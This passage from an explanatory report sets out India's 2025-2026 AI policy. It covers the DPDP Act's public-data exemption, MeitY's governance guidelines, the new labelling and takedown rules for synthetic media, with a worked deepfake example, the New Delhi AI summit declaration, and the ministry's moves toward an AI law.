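No confirmed article by Deep deals with AI training under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. The Act requires a company that handles digital personal data to have the person's consent or another ground listed in the Act. The company must also explain its purpose, keep the data secure and delete it when the purpose ends. AI developers can't ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, so section 3(c)(ii) is important to them. Under that section, the Act doesn't apply to personal data that the person concerned made public or that somebody else was legally required to publish.

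If the customer who reviewed the builder included their own phone number in the review, the Act does not protect it, but it would if a neighbour had posted the number instead. A program that collects both pages can't easily distinguish the two cases. Experts raise this problem of mixed datasets in Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout still leaves AI training and bias* (2025).

A separate exemption covers research if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the work meets official standards. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, argue that even together the two exemptions do not permit all AI training. The government takes a stricter view of scraping, the automated collection of web pages. According to IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, it told Parliament that scrapers of public data must still meet consent and other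 obligations. That is correct for the neighbour's post, but it seems to conflict with the text of the Act for the customer's own post, and a minister's answer can't narrow an exemption that Parliament enacted.

HSA Advocates' *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) records that MeitY issued the detailed rules on 13 November 2025. The provisions that create a regulator took effect immediately. Most of the duties on companies are scheduled to begin 18 months later, in May 2027, so the main test of the public-data exemption is still to come.

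### The governance guidelines and the case for a law

A week before those rules, on 5 November 2025, MeitY released its general policy on AI. The Hindu covered it the same day in *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025), whose author is unconfirmed. The term "hands-off" reflects the account of Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who led the drafting committee. He said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because "we don't want it to be viewed as something that throttles AI adoption".

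MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) contains seven principles, which it calls sutras: trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable by design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. The Hindu's list gives the third as "responsible innovation", which almost nobody opposes. This omits the most contentious part of the principle, the committee's view that innovation should come before caution when other things are equal.

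Deep's report is better on what had changed since the draft of January 2025, which came from a group under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Sood. Deep found that the draft stressed reducing risk, and that the final guidelines dropped much of its groundwork from the OECD and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The principles support this, since the draft had eight, including one on privacy and security, and the final guidelines have seven, with none specifically on privacy. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) emphasises continuity with the draft. This is a fair description of the governance mechanisms, since both texts rely on voluntary commitments, existing laws and coordination between ministries.

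The committee proposed three bodies, which The Hindu's report mentions only as "key governance institutions". The Press Information Bureau identifies them as the AI Governance Group, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee and the AI Safety Institute. The group would coordinate the ministries, the expert committee would advise the group, and the institute would test AI systems and study their risks. Existing regulators and courts, not these bodies, would continue to hear individuals' complaints and fine companies.

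The guidelines are not binding, even on the government. Rahul Matthan, the lawyer who compared AI to aviation in Deep's 2024 explainer, sat on the committee. In *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* (2025), he stresses that they are recommendations and that the government must decide which ones to carry out.

The committee suggested amending existing laws where necessary and drafting new ones as risks emerge, rather than proposing an AI law. Krishnan told reporters that the government had no immediate plans for a law but would act quickly if it urgently needed one. Tech Policy Press' *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing* criticises the plan as mostly self-regulation by industry and quotes Krishnan describing a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The Hindu's report quotes Ravindran, Krishnan and another ministry official,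 Abhishek Singh, but no critics.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, the digital rights group that opposed binding advisories, wants enforceable rights instead of voluntary principles. Its disagreement with the government is largely about how much existing law covers. The government's case is strong when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal money, because cheating and impersonation are crimes whatever the tool. It is much weaker when a private lender's model rejects people from a poor district. Under the fairness principle, the lender should avoid this, but the principle gives a rejected applicant no right to an explanation or a fresh decision. India also has no general law against discrimination by private companies. The applicant could complain to the lender, and perhaps to the banking regulator, but might never learn that the district was the reason.

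## AI labels, faster takedowns, the New Delhi summit and plans for a law

MeitY's governance guidelines left most AI risks to existing laws and voluntary principles, but the ministry was already preparing binding rules on deepfakes. On 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the guidelines, it published draft amendments to the IT Rules that would make platforms label AI-generated content. It issued the final version on 10 February 2026, and the amendments took effect on 20 February, the day an international AI summit in New Delhi ended.

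The March 2024 advisory had also called for labels, but it was only a letter. The new duties are part of the IT Rules, so a platform that neglects them can lose its safe harbour.

### What needs a label

The amendments apply to "synthetically generated information". As Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains, this means audio, images or video created or altered by computer so that it looks authentic and shows people or events that seem real. The definition doesn't cover text, so Gemini's written answer about Modi, which set off the 2024 dispute, would not need a label.

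LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) reproduces The Hindu's explainer on the amendments. The explainer's author is unconfirmed. According to the explainer, the October draft covered any audiovisual content that AI had generated or modified. The final rules are narrower, exempting special effects in films and photos that a phone's camera app retouches automatically.

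The law firm Hogan Lovells lists the exclusions more formally: good-faith corrections such as colour adjustment and compression, ordinary documents and teaching materials that create no false record, and translation or accessibility work that doesn't change the substance. Camera retouching fits easily under the first. Film effects are harder to classify, because a computer-generated crowd can look entirely real and making one is more than a correction. A studio might have to rely partly on the ministry's public assurances.

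MeitY published answers to common questions on 11 February. According to Outlook Money's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026), the answers confirm that educational material and technical improvements need no label if they don't misrepresent anything. This makes good faith part of the test, which is awkward for platforms because software can't determine why somebody made a video.

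Some early commentary read the duty too broadly. ThePrint's opinion piece *India's AI rules risk curbing lawful content* opens with a clip of human-like cats starring in soap operas, which it says a user must now declare as AI-generated. Such a clip probably falls outside the definition, because few viewers would mistake it for a real event. Users may still have to declare it in practice, since platforms risk little by labelling a harmless video and more by missing a deepfake, which gives them a reason to ask about every upload.

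The draft would also have required watermarks covering 10% of the screen. The government dropped this after companies said it was difficult across different formats, according to Mathrubhumi's *3 hour AI content removal rule*. The final rules require only a "prominent" label, which suits companies that publish in many formats but leaves unclear what the ministry will accept.

In April 2026, the government proposed a stricter version that would require a clear label to stay visible throughout a video. This would stop people from removing a label by trimming the first few seconds, although they could still crop one out of a corner. The Pioneer still described the change as a proposal in early July.

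### Declarations, detection and hidden marks

The rules apply to services that generate synthetic content and to the networks that carry it. A service that offers an AI video tool must use technical measures to stop people from making unlawful material, including child sexual abuse imagery, intimate images of people without their consent, forged documents and deceptive portrayals of real people. It must label lawful videos and embed permanent metadata in them, with an identifier that links each file to the service. It can't let users remove the label or the metadata.

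The large social networks covered by rule 4 must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the content if it turns out to be synthetic. A network fails its due diligence if it knowingly allows content that breaks these rules.

A senior MeitY official argued in The Hindu's explainer that large platforms already run tools to detect synthetic content, so the rules merely formalise existing practice. When detection fails, the explainer describes a fallback in the form of invisible labels that one company adds and another can read. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include some AI companies and platforms, sets standards for these labels. The official said the ministry did not want to endorse any single scheme.

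Hidden labels work well when an honest user moves a file between two participating companies. They do much less against someone determined to deceive, who can take a screenshot (a new file without the old metadata) or generate the video with a freely downloadable model that adds no mark. Platforms depend most on detection software in these cases. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes how much the duty to take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" demands as an open question. A company therefore can't be sure in advance whether a detector that misses, say, one fake in ten meets that duty.

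### The new time limits

The same amendments cut the time that platforms have to respond to orders and complaints.

| What starts the clock | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A user's complaint about nudity, impersonation or similar content | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A user's request to remove most other content that rule 3(1)(b) forbids | 72 hours | 36 hours |
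| Other user complaints | About two weeks | One week |

The Hindu's explainer stresses in its opening paragraph that the shorter limits cover all content, not only AI-generated posts. This matters even to people who never use AI, but it was easy to miss. Mathrubhumi's headline calls the change a "3 hour AI content removal rule", and The Pioneer's summary also ties the three hours to synthetic content.

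The explainer is less reliable on user complaints. It says platforms now have 36 hours, down from 72, to deal with reports of "sensitive" content. Outlook Money's *Govt tightens AI content rules* gives 36 hours as the limit for general complaints and two hours for sensitive ones, and NDTV's *From 36 To 3 Hours* also gives two hours for sensitive cases. Someone who relied on the explainer would have expected to wait up to 36 hours for an intimate picture of themselves to be removed.

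According to Hogan Lovells, the three-hour limit applies only to orders from courts and the government. Mint's *New IT rules mandate labels for AI, deepfake takedowns* (2026) makes a different mistake, saying that a user's report can also trigger the limit. If that were true, anybody could force a network to choose between deleting a post and risking its safe harbour, which the Supreme Court tried to prevent in *Shreya Singhal*.

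### A deepfake from upload to removal

Suppose the customer who accused the builder of bribery now wants a realistic video of the builder handing cash to a safety inspector. An AI video service covered by the rules should try to block the request, so the customer runs a free model on a home computer instead. The resulting file carries no label or identifier.

At 9 a.m. the customer uploads the video to a large social network and declares that it is not synthetic, which the network has to check. If its software detects the fake, the network should refuse the upload rather than just label it, because the rules prohibit deceptive deepfakes of real people. If the software misses it, the video appears without a label, but the network has probably not broken the rules as long as its checks were reasonable.

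The builder finds the video at 10 a.m. and complains of impersonation, which gives the network until noon to remove it. Before February, it would have had until 10 a.m. the next day. By contrast, a complaint about the written accusation created no duty to delete it, and the builder's surest remedy was a court order. If the police sent a notice about the video instead, the network would have three hours, one more than after the builder's complaint.

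After removing the video, the network can suspend the customer's account. It must also have warned its users that it may reveal their identity to the victim if they misuse synthetic content. If the network ignores the complaint, it risks losing its safe harbour, and the builder can try to sue it along with the customer.

The network has only two hours to decide whether the video is fake. The builder could send exactly the same complaint if he really had paid a bribe and the customer had filmed it. A moderator can rarely establish in that time what happened on a building site, and deleting the video is safer for the company.

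### The free-speech objection

The same incentive applies to government notices. DW notes that authorities can order the removal of content that breaks any Indian law, including those on national security and public order. It is much harder to judge whether a political post breaks these laws than whether a photograph breaks the ban on intimate images. ThePrint's opinion piece calls the three-hour limit unprecedented and argues that the rules could curb lawful content.

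According to SuperKalam's *Too fake to be good* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates, The Hindu's editorial of 13 February raised similar concerns about free expression and objected that the government had made the changes without public warning or open consultation. That criticism is fair for the takedown limits but not for the labels, which had been open to comment since October.

Krishnan defended the limits in the interview with Deep, saying that harmful posts can go viral and do all their damage within 24 to 36 hours, and that most companies had needed only an hour or two to remove content. His first argument is strong for sexual deepfakes, which gain viewers every hour and give the platform little to investigate.

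The second argument is weaker than it looks, because Krishnan's figure describes typical cases and critics of the rule are mainly worried about unusual ones. If companies already remove most content within two hours, a three-hour limit changes little in the easy cases. It matters most in disputed cases, when a company might want its lawyers to read the notice or ask the agency which law the post breaks.

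### What Deep asked Krishnan

Krishnan began the February interview, at an event called The Hindu MIND, by describing the government's support for computing, datasets and models, according to the copy on LexisNexis. He ended that answer by saying that "when there is a need to regulate, we stand ready to regulate". Deep asked what regulation would look like in practice. Krishnan replied that the government would use existing laws as far as possible: the IT Act for online content, copyright law for training data and the DPDP Act for personal data. Some of these needed "tweaking, tightening", he said, and the labelling rules were an example. He did not mention a separate AI law. His reply is a useful record of the ministry's position five months before it changed.

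Krishnan called labelling a matter of the public's "right to know" and "a very minor requirement" that was fairly easy to meet technically. His claim that it is easy is plausible for a service that labels its own output but doubtful for a network that has to recognise other companies' output. None of the published questions tests this claim.

Deep also asked why the government was reportedly cutting the time companies had to comply with the DPDP Act from 18 months to 12. "We have not shortened it," Krishnan replied, but he said the ministry was asking companies whether it could, having heard that 18 months was a little too long and that firms were ready for parts of the law. The ministry was therefore still considering a shorter deadline, which mattered to companies planning around the later date.

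Suhasini Haidar, one of Deep's colleagues, asked the most confrontational question. She wanted to know where MeitY's responsibility lay when people in government were putting out AI videos that incited violence. Krishnan did not address videos by people in government, but said that official blocking was a tiny share of all removals and that the ministry acts on the material brought before it.

Another colleague, Varghese K. George, cited a commentator who had compared AI to COVID-19 in February 2020, just before it changed everything. Krishnan doubted the practical value of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and called this vision "still far off". He preferred smaller, specialised models. That view fits a policy of adjusting existing laws, because a specialised model such as a crop-disease detector raises few problems that current regulators can't handle.

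### The summit and its declaration

The India AI Impact Summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the first in the Global South. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) credits the summit with a $200 billion boost. The interview with Krishnan is Deep's only confirmed work on the summit, and no confirmed article by Deep covers the declaration or the later plans for an AI law.

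Haidar asked Krishnan whether India wanted to create an international body for AI ethics and safety. Krishnan said India could be a natural leader in affordable AI but "not necessarily in AI governance or regulation", and hoped something would come out in the final declaration.

The summit's participants agreed in a declaration that the world best realises AI's promise when all of humanity shares the benefits (AI Impact Summit, 2026). MeriTalk, an American site on government technology, quotes a passage that stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation.

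News On AIR, the state broadcaster's news service, counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed the declaration in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The total later passed 90, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* lists China, the European Union and every G7 country among the signatories. The American signature was the most surprising, since the United States had refused to sign the previous summit's statement in Paris.

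The long list of signatories does not show agreement on regulation. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, as saying "We totally reject global governance of AI". His government could still sign because the text is built on voluntary measures, which commit signatories to very little.

Kratsios also argued for updating existing frameworks and regulating AI sector by sector, which is close to what Krishnan had told Deep. The two governments differed more on online content. India's binding rules on labels and takedowns, which apply to American companies such as Google and Meta, came into force on the day the summit ended.

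### From existing laws to a promised consultation

The ministry's position began to shift in June. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the news agency PTI that India's information technology law long predated the rapid rise of AI and that the country might need a new legal framework. On 3 July, Krishnan said that existing law had been adequate for early concerns such as deepfakes but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". He would not predict when a law might appear, because officials can prepare a draft but do not control what happens to it afterwards. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026), a report in The New Indian Express, connected the change to cyber threats as well as deepfakes.

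On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. The paper would form the basis of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). By "techno-legal" he meant combining technology with regulation, because he thought legislation alone could not govern AI. The February rules are an example, since they create a legal duty that companies meet with metadata and detection software.

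IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that the government's paper would focus on safety, and that Vaishnaw emphasized the harm deepfakes do. He expected industry to take primary responsibility for the risks. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that two weeks later he said AI's risks now justified a law.

Deepfakes are the weakest of these reasons for a new statute, because the government had just written detailed rules about them under the existing one. Cyberattacks are a better reason, because the IT Rules govern intermediaries, and a company that develops a model may not be one, as the Calcutta High Court provisionally found in OpenAI's case. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, India can prosecute the criminal. But no Indian rule requires the developer to test whether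 the model can help with such attacks before releasing it, and MeitY dropped its one attempt to require prior approval after two weeks in March 2024. A testing requirement would be hard to fit into rules for platforms that host other people's posts.

The paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Krishnan's ministry said it needed more time because advanced models had progressed, though in February he had thought the agentic vision far off.

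A consultation paper binds nobody, so the ministry could publish one now and add to it later. Waiting has some merit, because if a paper were drafted in October around deepfakes and job training, its questions to the public might be the wrong ones by December. But the models are unlikely to stop changing, so the ministry could use the same reason to postpone the paper again.
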